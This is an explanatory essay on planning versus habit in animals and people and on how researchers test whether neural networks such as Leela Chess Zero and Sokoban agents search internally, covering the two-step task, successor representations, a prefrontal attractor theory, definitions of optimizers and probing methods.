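Devaluation yields only a few measurements, because an experimenter can't keep making a flavour repellent and then attractive again. In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task, which gives information on every trial. A person first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state a on 70% of trials (a common transition) and to state b on 30% (a rare transition), and B does the reverse. In either state, the person then chooses between two options, and the choice may bring a reward.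 The reward probabilities of the four options drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the person has to keep learning.

The two kinds of control respond differently to a reward that follows a rare transition. Suppose that all values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.5 and common transitions have probability 0.8, as in the calculation above. The agent chooses A, reaches state b by a rare transition, and receives a reward. A model-free agent raises its value for A to 0.75 and will probably choose A again. A model-based agent raises its value for state b to 0.75. That makes A worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 and B worth 0.70, so the agent will probably switch to B, which usually leads to state b.

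| Last trial | Model-free agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

Whether the model-free agent repeats its choice depends only on the reward. For the model-based agent, the effect of a reward depends on whether the transition before it was common or rare, which is a statistical interaction between transition and reward. People typically show a mixture of the two patterns. Rewards make them more likely to repeat a choice overall, but less so after rare transitions. Researchers often summarize the mixture by fitting a weight w to a person's choices, where w = 1 means purely model-based and w = 0 means purely model-free.

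Friedel and colleagues gave 18 men both the devaluation test and the two-step task. Those who responded more strongly to devaluation also made more model-based choices, which suggests that the tests measure the same thing. But the evidence is weak, because four of the men did not complete the devaluation test properly, leaving at most 14 for the comparison.

### Habits that look like plans

In the original two-step task, planning does not increase reward. Akam and colleagues simulated a model-free agent and a model-based agent, each with the settings that earned it the most reward. The model-free agent was rewarded on 55.8% of trials and the model-based agent on 55.7%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. Kool and colleagues tested a wide range of settings and found none in which more model-based control increased reward. People may still plan if an experimenter explains the task, but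 an animal that has to discover the rules has little reason to plan.

Akam and colleagues simulated a reduced version of the task to make planning worthwhile. Common transitions have probability 0.8, each second-step state offers only one action, and the two states' reward probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which swap between blocks of trials. The model-based agent earned an average of 0.649 rewards per trial, and the model-free agent earned 0.594. Always choosing the better action would earn 0.68.

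But in the reduced task the model-free agent also showed an interaction of transition and reward, although its update rule ignores transitions. The cause lies in what the agent's values were before the trial began. Call a choice correct if its common transition leads to the state that currently pays better. The four possible trials then have these probabilities:

| Trial | After a correct choice | After an incorrect choice |
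|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Suppose the agent chooses correctly 70% of the time. Then 90% of its rewarded common trials began with a correct choice, but only 37% of its rewarded rare trials did. Before a correct choice, the chosen action usually has a much higher cached value than the other action. Before an incorrect choice, the two values are usually closer, or the agent was exploring and took the action it valued less. The agent is therefore more likely to repeat its choice after a rewarded common trial than after a rewarded rare one, even though it learned the same amount from both.

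Akam and colleagues removed this effect by adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices. The model-free agent's interaction disappeared, while the model-based agent's shrank by about a third. If the reward probabilities drifted instead of switching, the term also had to reflect how far apart they were. The false interaction was so small in the original task that they did not think it affected earlier studies of people.

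Another kind of model-free agent, which Akam and colleagues call reward-as-cue, goes undetected even with the correction. It uses the outcome of one trial as a signal for what to choose in the next. It chooses A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. Ordinary model-free learning can arrive at these four responses, since they remain the best ones whichever state currently gives more reward. They produce exactly the model-based column in the table of staying and switching, even though the agent never considers where A or B leads and its stored values do not change from block to block.

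An agent using the reward-as-cue rule also earns more reward than the standard model-free agent. Except just after a swap, the previous outcome points to the better action 80% of the time, so the agent earns about 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608 per trial, compared with 0.594 for the model-free agent. An overtrained animal would have both the incentive and the experience to learn the rule. Checking whether earlier trials affect choices can reveal it, because an agent using the rule responds only to the last trial, whereas a model-based agent also responds to earlier ones, with gradually declining weight.

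A third agent, called latent-state, passes even that check. It assumes that the world is in one of two conditions, "a pays more" or "b pays more", and uses Bayes's rule to update its belief after each trial. If it starts from even odds, one reward in state a raises the probability of "a pays more" to 0.80 and a second raises it to 0.94 (ignoring the small chance of a swap in between). A fixed rule then maps the belief to an action. The latent-state agent's choices closely resemble the model-based agent's, including the gradually declining influence of earlier trials, and it earns about as much. It infers the state of the world at run time, but its choice of action given that inference is a stored response.

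Akam and colleagues could still tell the two agents apart by fitting both models to the complete sequence of choices, since each agent's own model fitted its data best. This works only if the researcher thinks to include the right alternative in the comparison.

### Plans that look like habits

A planner can also be mistaken for a model-free learner. Suppose a person plans but expects each action to lead where it led last time. If A leads to state b by a rare transition and brings a reward, this person expects A to lead to b again and repeats it. If there is no reward, the person switches. These choices match the model-free column, although the person consults a model of the task every time. Akam and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated model-based agent that gave too much weight to the latest transition.

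*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes a problem that Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found by accident while studying habits. Rewards sometimes had negative effects on people's choices, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, so the researchers replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects in a physical system. They meant only to reduce confusion, but the new instructions removed all evidence of model-free learning.

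Feher da Silva and Hare then used simulations and earlier data to show that a planner with a mistaken model can easily look like a mixture of planner and habit learner. They also found ample evidence that people form such models. This undermines the usual reading of w, because an intermediate value could reflect either two systems or one system with a mistaken model.

Another possibility is that people plan in larger units. Someone tying a shoelace chooses to tie it and then runs through the movements without deciding on each. Dezfouli and Balleine have argued that such action sequences explain all the behavior in the two-step task that looks model-free. Suppose a person commits in advance to "left, then left", passes through the unexpected state without noticing it, and sees a picture of money. The person learns that "left, then left" leads to money and repeats it, just as a model-free agent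 would repeat "left".

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, point out that this explanation requires people to think of the task as having two endings, money and no money. They replaced the all-or-nothing reward with payoffs from −5 to 5, so a person who treated each payoff as a separate ending would have to track 11 endings and 44 changing probabilities. Remembering the current payoff of each final choice is easier, and a planner that does this no longer looks model-free, even if it uses action sequences. In two experiments, participants showed signs of both action sequences and model-free control over single actions. But the experiments targeted action sequences, so mistaken models of the task could still explain some choices that looked model-free.

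### Between caching and planning

A decision can also combine computation with stored values. In 2016, Mehdi Keramati, Peter Smittenaar, Ray Dolan and Peter Dayan tested a strategy called plan-until-habit, in which a person simulates a few steps ahead and then uses the cached value of the state reached. Chess programs do something similar when they stop searching at some position and estimate its value. In a task with three steps, Keramati and colleagues found that people's choices fitted this strategy, and that time pressure made them plan less far ahead. On this account, habit and planning are the two ends of a range of simulation depths.

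Even the standard model-based agent in the two-step task computes only one step and looks up the rest from cached values. Kool and colleagues give its formula, which multiplies the probability of reaching each second-step state by the best cached value there. The agent learns those cached values by the same rule as the model-free agent.

The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, splits the work differently. For each state, the agent caches how often it expects to visit every other state, counting later visits less. To evaluate a state, it multiplies these expected visits by the rewards currently available and adds up the results. If T is the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's usual behaviour and γ is a discount between 0 and 1, the matrix of expected visits is:

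```
M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …
```

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from room 1 to room 2 to room 3, where the walk ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its expected discounted visits to the three rooms, starting from room 1, are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If room 3 contains a reward of 10, room 1 is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Removing the reward reduces this value to zero at once, so the agent passes a devaluation test. But if somebody locks the door between rooms 2 and 3, the agent still uses the cached 0.81 and values room 1 at 8.1 until it has relearned its expected visits. A model-based agent that knew about the lock would change its estimate immediately.

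Changing the rewards, as in devaluation, is a separate test from changing the routes. An experimenter who tested only for devaluation would therefore group the successor representation with planning, although it has amortized the prediction of where the agent will go.

### Reusing earlier thoughts

People also seem to amortize reasoning that doesn't involve rewards. In 2014, Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman asked people questions about probabilities, some of which contained a simpler question. Participants who had already answered the simpler question answered the complex one faster, and their first answer predicted their second. Neither effect would appear if participants worked out every question from scratch.

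Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz, Goodman and Gershman extended this in 2018 with pairs of questions about what natural scenes contain. The way they posed the first question influenced the answer to the second, but only if the two were related. By making some participants do another mental task at the same time, they found evidence that people keep a summary of the earlier inference and not the full set of probabilities. Reusing an earlier inference takes less computation but carries over its errors, much as a shared encoder does in a variational autoencoder.

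The brain may also prepare stored answers while an animal is resting. The hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, contains cells that fire when the animal is at particular places. These cells sometimes also fire in rapid sequence when the animal is not moving through those places. Researchers call this replay, and many have interpreted it as planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes mixed evidence for this interpretation. In some experiments with rats, the replayed path predicted where the animal went next, but in another it did not, and tended to cover places that had been rewarding earlier or that the rat had not visited recently.

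Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw reviewed this research in 2026. According to NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), they argue that simulating a choice just before making it is only one form of planning, and perhaps not the most common. In their view, mental simulation is mostly for learning, with replay training other circuits that can later respond quickly. If so, some habits are the stored results of deliberation, and an animal could respond well to a situation it had simulated but never experienced.

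### A plan as a stable pattern of activity

How neurons might plan at the moment of choice is less clear. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, wrote that the brain's planning algorithms "remain largely unknown". Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impairs performance on tasks in which different goals matter at different times. Recordings from mice and monkeys that have memorized a sequence of actions show that separate groups of prefrontal neurons simultaneously represent each upcoming step.

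Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* that such neurons could work out a new sequence as well as hold a memorized one. Their theory uses an attractor, a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after small disturbances. For example, among neurons that track which way an animal is facing, cells for similar directions excite each other and cells for different directions inhibit each other, so the group settles on a single direction.

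In Jensen and colleagues' spacetime attractor, each neuron stands for being at a particular place after a particular number of actions. A neuron excites those for neighbouring places one action earlier and one action later, and neurons for different places at the same time compete. The network also receives the animal's current location and the reward available at each place and time. It then updates all the firing rates repeatedly until they stop changing. In the stable pattern, the rate for place i after δ actions is proportional to a product of three factors:

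```
exp(β × reward at i after δ actions)
× summed rates of i's neighbours after δ − 1 actions
× summed rates of i's neighbours after δ + 1 actions
```

Here β controls how strongly reward counts. The second factor favours places the animal can reach from its present location, and the third favours places from which it can go on to something good.

In the 5 by 5 maze from earlier, the animal has six actions available. The neurons for the cells to the right of S and below S both get support from the neuron for being at S now. But G is five moves from the cell below and seven from the cell to the right. With five actions left, only the neuron for the cell below can also get support from the neuron for being at G after six actions. Influence spreads through the time steps forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, and the network settles on the six-step path. The animal takes the first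 move, and the rest of the plan shifts forward by one step.

This is iterative inference, because the network repeatedly improves one representation of the whole path rather than trying paths one after another, as a sequential search does. Jensen and colleagues derive this process from an approximation to the posterior over paths that treats each time step as independent, like the factorized Gaussians in variational inference. If two routes are equally good, this approximation cannot represent that the path follows either one route throughout or the other, and the network settles on one of them, which may differ from trial to trial.

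Jensen and colleagues compared the attractor with model-free learning and the successor representation on 4 by 4 mazes. Model-free learning, which uses cached values, worked when the goal never moved. The successor representation also worked when each trial had a new goal, but not when the goal moved during the trial, because it adds up visits without recording when they happen. The attractor worked in both cases, and also on a task with a separate random reward for every place and time. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage comes simply from representing time. A successor representation over places and times could also intercept a moving goal.

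Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units on the task with random rewards, to see whether training would lead to the same solution. The networks only had to output the next action, and they received the rewards before the first move but not afterwards. Probes could read the planned location at each future step from the activations. To examine the weights, the researchers identified the directions of activity that represented each place and time. The connections between neighbouring time steps correlated with the layout of the maze at 0.91, compared with 0.72 for other mazes.

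An intervention supported this reading. In a maze with two good routes, Jensen and colleagues pushed a trained network's activity towards one location on the slightly worse route. A weak push had no effect, but a strong one switched the represented plan to that whole route, including steps they had not directly changed. When the push ended, the trained network returned to the better route, whereas the hand-built attractor stayed on the worse one. The trained network had only one stable pattern here, which may make it less likely to get stuck on a poor plan.

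Networks trained on simpler tasks, with a fixed or moving goal, did not reliably represent future steps and failed on the task with random rewards. A network that had learned the harder task could do the simpler ones, but it used larger weights and more activity. Training therefore seems to produce this kind of planning only when cheaper solutions fail. (Researchers have also found plans inside recurrent networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.)

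In further experiments, the walls changed on every trial. The trained networks represented moves between places instead of the places, and input about a wall suppressed the representations of moves it blocked. The networks could handle different mazes without changing their weights.

In March 2026, eLife published reviews of the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer doubted that the model is an attractor network in the usual sense, since the trained networks ran for few time steps. The other asked whether the plan would persist without continuous input. It does not persist in the hand-built version of the model, where activity spread out again around the starting place when Jensen and colleagues switched off the reward input. The final version of the paper, from October 2026, states that the stable patterns depend on continuing input. The trained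 networks, however, had to keep a plan for up to six moves without reward input.

Both reviewers also asked where the reward inputs come from. The theory assumes that something else has already worked out how rewarding each place will be at each future time. In the task with random rewards, working this out is not most of the planning, because the inputs do not specify which places the animal can reach in succession, and the animal may have to pass through several places with small rewards to reach a large one. But for an animal that has to estimate future rewards itself, the theory leaves out a large part of the problem.

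The plans were also short, at six steps in most of the analyses, with some tests of the hand-built network at 16 and 32. The number of neurons grows in proportion to the number of places multiplied by the number of steps, and Jensen and colleagues suggest stacking a coarse planner on a detailed one to plan further ahead. No experiment has yet tested the theory in an animal. It predicts, for example, that stimulating the neurons for a place three steps ahead should draw the animal to that place three steps later.

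Other models plan one simulated step at a time. The Neural Dynamics and Control Group at Cambridge describes a 2024 model by Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Mattar as a network that can either act or first imagine a sequence of actions. It learned to imagine when the benefit was worth the time, and the sequences resembled hippocampal replay in rodents. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a network that also selects which computation to perform next. Each computation returns a piece of information, such as the simulated result of one action, and slightly reduces the reward. On planning problems, the network learned something like best-first search, which always extends the most promising path so far, and it reproduced patterns in people's eye movements.

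These models and the spacetime attractor may be compatible. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the attractor works in familiar environments, where the connections already store the layout, and that slower step-by-step search takes over in new ones.

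## What counts as internal search and what would reveal it

The spacetime attractor finds a whole path by adjusting one pattern of activity until it stops changing. Whether this counts as search depends on which of several definitions researchers use. The definition also affects how to interpret an experiment, because the same result can show that a network plans under one definition without showing whether it searches under another.

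### Three definitions compared

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it does no searching itself and keeps water in only because a person searched for a design that would. Hubinger and colleagues add that any behavior can be described as maximizing some objective, even if that objective is just "do what this system does". Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behavior.

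Other AI safety researchers distinguish direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer computes a response to each new situation by optimizing some objective, as a chess program does when it searches a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer uses a learned mapping from situations to responses, as in amortized inference, from which the term comes.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent may predict these consequences in any way, whereas earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning assumed a separate model of the environment, which this network lacks.

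| | Optimizer | Direct optimizer | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses | Any output, including a plan | Any response | An action, by way of a sequence of future actions |
| Candidates | Several, from a space of possibilities | One is enough if it keeps improving | At least one plan |
| Standard of evaluation | An objective that the system explicitly represents | An objective that it applies at run time | Predicted consequences |
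| Predicting what actions lead to | Optional | Optional | Necessary |
| Effect on the output | The system looks for high-scoring candidates | The response is the result of the optimization | The plans must influence the action |

The five-layer Gaussian network, which takes one gradient step per layer, meets some of the definitions but not others. It is a direct optimizer because it improves its estimate for the case at hand, but it is not a planner because it has no actions to plan. It is doubtful that it is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, since it updates a single estimate and its weights contain the gradient of the objective but not the objective itself.

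The requirement of an explicit objective is the hardest to apply. In the wavefront method, the objective is easy to see because the number in each cell is its distance from the goal. Dead-end filling solves many of the same mazes without scoring anything. There is no agreed test for whether a network with millions of weights represents an objective explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether any particular model is one.

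### Iteration, look-ahead, planning and search

Iteration, look-ahead, planning and search often occur together, but each can occur without the next.

The Gaussian network iterates. It has no look-ahead, because its task involves no future steps.

A driver who has memorized a route moves into the left lane because the next turn is a left. This is look-ahead, since the driver represents a future step and uses it to choose the present one. It isn't planning, because the driver does not evaluate where the route leads.

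Now suppose the driver makes up a route, works out that it takes 40 minutes, and sets off because that is fast enough. This is planning but not search, because the driver considered only one route and compared its time with a fixed limit. Working out the times of three routes and taking the fastest would be search.

Search also occurs without planning. A spelling checker might list twenty words similar to "serach", score each by how common it is and how few letters differ, and suggest the one with the best score. It generates and compares candidates, but the candidates are words rather than sequences of actions.

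In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which outputs a probability for each move. They claim that the network looks ahead along a single line of play. They did not test whether it compares several lines, which they say one might call search.

### A machine that looks everything up

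In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by lookup. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and again picks one to continue from. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could talk sensibly for an hour about anything.

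Block calls one version of this machine a tree-searcher, but it only looks for an entry that matches the conversation so far. It never evaluates whether one reply is better than another, so it fails all three definitions. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of any model that learns the correct output for every input separately.

Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, search is a process by definition, so two systems can give the same response to every possible input even though only one of them searches.

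No physical system could hold such a table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at a single turn of such a conversation. As with the mazes, this rules out a complete table but not heuristics.

### When the search happened earlier or elsewhere

A program could fill in the table of 5 by 5 mazes by running the wavefront on every layout. Chess programs use similar tables for endgames with few pieces. The search is finished before the system receives a case, so the system that reads the table is amortized.

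In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. He plays brilliantly without evaluating any moves, because the grandmasters do the searching.

McDermott thinks people dismiss Block's table too quickly. If a program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert the program into a table that covers an hour of conversation. McDermott regards this table as an optimized version of the program and would grant it whatever mental states the program has. This may be right about beliefs, but it does not carry over to search at run time, because the conversion does the generating and comparing in advance and leaves only lookup.

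McDermott also imagines a troupe of actors who pretend to be somebody's aunt. Before the judge types a remark, they record a reply to every remark the judge could make. Next they record replies to every possible pair of remarks, then to every sequence of three, until they have recorded the whole conversation tree. McDermott sees no stage at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

The boundary between searching now and having searched earlier is also gradual. Some chess programs search during the opponent's turn. If a program prepares answers to 30 possible moves and the opponent plays one of them, it uses a thirtieth of its answers. A complete table, with an answer for every position, uses a far smaller share. How far a system amortizes therefore depends on how many cases its computation covers besides the one that occurs. This matters for recurrent networks that keep their activations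 between moves, because a plan present at the start of a move may come from search during earlier moves.

### A search laid out in layers

A designer can also build a tree search into a network without loops. Suppose that every position allows 4 moves and the network looks three moves ahead:

1. Three layers compute the 4 positions after one move, the 16 after two and the 64 after three.
2. A fourth layer scores the 64 positions.
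3. Three more layers pass the best scores back, from 64 to 16 to 4 to the single best first move.

This network generates, evaluates and compares 64 sequences on every input, in seven layers. A search that evaluates all its candidates in one round is the limiting case of iterative inference, with a single iteration. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as a real example of a network with a built-in search, and count it as an optimizer. It runs a tree search over internal representations of states as part of computing the values of actions.

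Statisticians would still call this network amortized as a whole, as they would the five-layer Gaussian network.

### Patterns that span several moves

Chess players know many tactics by sight. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A player who finds the knight move may have worked out this sequence or recognized the arrangement of pieces.

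Erik Jenner argued about this with p.b., who writes on the online forum LessWrong, in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*. p.b. describes how a network could learn the tactic without looking ahead. It would first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good if the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as an enemy bishop on d2 that could drop back to h6 and block the check, or an enemy knight on g2 that guards h4.

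The pattern depends on h4, where the rook will land two moves later. Erasing the network's information about h4 will therefore make its answer worse, just as it would in a network that looks ahead. p.b. concludes that such experiments cannot distinguish pattern recognition from looking ahead, even in principle.

For p.b., look-ahead is a general procedure that simulates the predicted moves and evaluates the resulting positions. Such a procedure would detect the blocking bishop even if no training game had included one, because it would apply general knowledge about bishops to the simulated position.

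Jenner sees a continuous spectrum instead. A network could learn the tactic for exactly these squares, or also use the same mechanism for the mirror image. It could learn more broadly that the pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6, and so capture there with other pieces too. What it learns about the blocking bishop could extend to every mate along the h-file, then to every rook mate, and then to attacks on a trapped queen. The far end is a program with no complex heuristics, whose success depends only on how many moves ahead it must look and how many options there are at each move. Jenner places Leela somewhere in the middle. p.b. regards every step short of a real search algorithm as pattern recognition with increasingly general parts.

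p.b. proposed a thought experiment to separate the two. Train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether there is a forced checkmate. Remove one tactical motif from the checkmate examples but keep it in the examples of good moves. The network will still play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it can follow them to the mate and predict it. If it relies on patterns, it has never seen this motif paired with a mate, and should miss it.

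p.b. expected a network like Leela to predict few or none of these mates. Jenner expected a very narrow motif to carry over in any case, and was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. Jenner also thought it would matter how much computation the two predictions share. Success would thus be stronger evidence of look-ahead if the motif is broad and the two predictions share few layers.

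Jenner and p.b. are partly talking about different things. How widely a mechanism applies is a matter of degree, but whether the network represents and evaluates the position after the pawn's capture is closer to a yes-or-no question, at least for a given input. If it does so only for one kind of sacrifice, it still looks ahead, but narrowly. Dead-end filling, by contrast, applies to mazes of any size but never evaluates a path.

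### Can a network of fixed depth search?

Some researchers doubt that an ordinary network can do much searching in one forward pass. In its strongest version, the argument is:

1. Search requires repeating a process for as long as the problem demands.
2. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no loops.
3. Therefore, no search takes place within a forward pass.

The seven-layer network above is a counterexample to the first premise. It searches to a fixed depth, as many chess programs do when they are short of time. Parallel computation can also cover many steps in few layers. For the 5 by 5 maze, let D₁(i, j) be 0 if i and j are the same open cell, 1 if they are neighbouring open cells and infinite otherwise. Then apply this rule repeatedly:

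```
D₂ₙ(i, j) = smallest value, over all cells k, of Dₙ(i, k) + Dₙ(k, j)
```

The rule uses the best halfway point k. If Dₙ holds the correct distances for all routes of up to n moves, D₂ₙ holds them for routes of up to 2n moves. The range therefore grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 moves. Three doublings are enough to find the six-step path, compared with six rounds for the wavefront, and four are enough to find the ten-step detour. Five are enough for every 5 by 5 maze, because no shortest path in a maze that size is longer than 24 moves.

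Doubling requires more width than the wavefront. The wavefront stores one number for each of 25 cells, while doubling stores one for each of 625 pairs of cells and compares 25 halfway points for every pair, which takes 15,625 sums per round. A 50 by 50 maze needs only 12 doublings, but each takes about 16 billion sums.

So a fixed number of layers limits search without preventing it. The network cannot compute for longer on a harder input. With five doublings, it will miss any route longer than 32 moves. Width is also a poor substitute for depth if different sequences of moves rarely lead to the same position. With 30 moves available at each step, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 729 million of six.

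For some problems, no practical width is likely to be enough. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. So a network of fixed depth and practical width is unlikely to solve Sokoban puzzles of every size. Such a network could still look a few steps ahead and use heuristics for the rest. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning even in a network without recurrence that plays Sokoban on 8 by 8 boards.

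The limit applies to a single pass, so it does not bind recurrent networks or language models that write out intermediate steps.

Training might not produce search even in a network capable of it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that training works out in advance. They also conjecture, though they call this speculative, that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, their term for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. If they are right, limiting the number of layers favours heuristics. But training isn't guaranteed to find the shallowest or smallest solution, so we can't use the conjecture to determine what a particular network does.

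### What each method predicts

To tell lookup, heuristics and search apart, experimenters have to change something and see how the network responds.

| Experiment | Lookup | Heuristics | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow more running time | No improvement | Little improvement once the rules have applied | Better answers to hard cases, until the search is complete |
| Change the goal | Wrong answer, unless there is an entry for the new goal | Right answer only if the rules take the goal into account | Right answer for the new goal |
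| Use a larger instance than any in training | No entry | Right answer where the rules still hold | Right answer until time or layers run out |
| Alter a future step that the network represents | No such step to alter | The present move may change, but other steps do not adjust | The present move and the rest of the plan adjust |
| Remove an alternative that the network rejected | No effect | No effect, unless a rule used the part that changed | Same answer, but a quicker or clearer decision |

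If a network improves when it runs for longer, that is evidence of iteration, but not necessarily of search. The Gaussian network, for example, improves with every step without comparing candidates. A recurrent network may need several steps just to carry information from one side of the input to the other. The test can also miss search, because a network trained with a fixed number of steps may fail when it runs for longer, even if it searches.

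If experimenters change only the goal, a network that uses a successor representation would pass without searching, as an animal would in a devaluation test. Experimenters therefore need to change the available routes as well. A network that does search can still fail the test if training has built a fixed objective into its weights, such as reaching the top right corner.

A network can fail on larger instances for reasons unrelated to how it finds its answer, such as the longer input that contributed to the maze transformer's failures. Success is also ambiguous, because dead-end filling can solve larger mazes without search.

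Altering a network's representation of a future step can change its output even if the network isn't planning. For example, an experimenter might add a pattern of activity that represents "the path goes through the cell on the right", but the same pattern may directly cause later layers to output "move right now". A more informative test is to alter a step far from the present one and check whether the steps in between change to fit. The experimenter should also add random patterns of the same strength, as Bush and colleagues did, because any large enough disturbance can change a network's output.

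Removing a rejected alternative can change the output in a way that falsely suggests the network compared the alternatives. Policy networks usually turn scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Three moves with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second move becomes illegal, the first rises to 88% even though its score has not changed, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Experimenters should therefore look at the scores themselves or at earlier activations.

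A recurrent network allows a stronger version of the test. The experimenter lets the network settle on the six-step route through the 5 by 5 maze, erases whatever it represents about the longer route, and then adds the extra wall. If the network had kept the longer route as an alternative, it should take more time to find the detour than it would without the erasure.

### Probes that compute the answer themselves

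Several of these experiments rely on a probe to locate future steps or alternatives. A probe can mislead by performing the computation it is supposed to detect. The shortest path through a maze follows from the positions of the walls, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute it from the raw grid. The probe would then "find" the path in any network that merely passes the grid along.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. A probe might, for example, predict each word's part of speech from a language model's activations. Their control task instead gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in training would lead the model to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which label. If the probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones,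 it is probably reading something the model represents. If it does well on both, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

For the maze, one could assign a random number to each possible arrangement of walls around a cell and train the probe to predict that number instead of the cell's distance from the goal.

Control tasks mainly detect memorization, but a small probe that can't memorize random labels may still compute something simple from the input. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw Sokoban board for comparison. Jenner and colleagues compared Leela with a copy that had random weights. Their probe predicted the destination square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from Leela's activations and 15% from the copy's. This shows that training made the move much easier to read from the activations.

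A probe can also fail because it tests for the wrong thing. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict which action their agent would take at each of the next ten steps. Probes on the activations did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, so they concluded that the agent does not store its plan as a timed list of actions. Probes for what would happen at each square of the board worked far better. Someone who had used only the first kind of probe might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

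### Which evidence counts for more

The weakest evidence of internal search is that a network contains information about future steps, because that information may be a by-product of something else or easy to derive from the input.

Patching or ablation gives stronger evidence if it shows that the network uses this information. But the network could still be relying on the stored pattern of the knight on g6, because that pattern also depends on the square where the rook will land.

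Evidence that the network compares alternatives is stronger still. This requires at least two candidates inside the network, a value for each that reflects how good it is, and an output that follows those values. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* presents evidence that Leela represents more than one sequence of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behavior varied greatly between positions. Representing several sequences is necessary for search, but the network must also evaluate them to choose between them.

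The strongest evidence of internal search is that the network uses the same procedure to compare alternatives on inputs unlike those in training. If researchers have seen the procedure only on familiar inputs, the network might have learned a separate comparison for each familiar pattern. They have to show that the same components generate and evaluate candidates on unfamiliar inputs, because a simpler rule could also produce good answers.

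## Step-by-step algorithms carried out across layers

The five-layer network that improves a Gaussian estimate by one gradient step per layer was hypothetical. Since 2016, researchers have looked for similar procedures in trained networks, first in image classifiers and later in language models and small transformers.

### Residual networks as iterative refinement

According to the usual account of deep image classifiers, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before, progressing from edges to shapes to objects. Residual networks, introduced in 2015, did not fit this account well. Like the layers of a transformer, each block of a residual network adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

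In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie removed single layers from trained networks. A 15-layer network without skip connections then misclassified about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, which is chance level for ten classes. Removing a single layer from a residual network usually did little harm, and shuffling its layers often did little harm too. Both changes should have ruined its accuracy if every layer built a new representation for the next one to use.

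Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks instead estimate the same features. The first block in a group (a "stage") gives a rough estimate, and the others refine it. If so, each block's value for a feature should be right on average:

```
average over images of (aₖ − A) = 0
```

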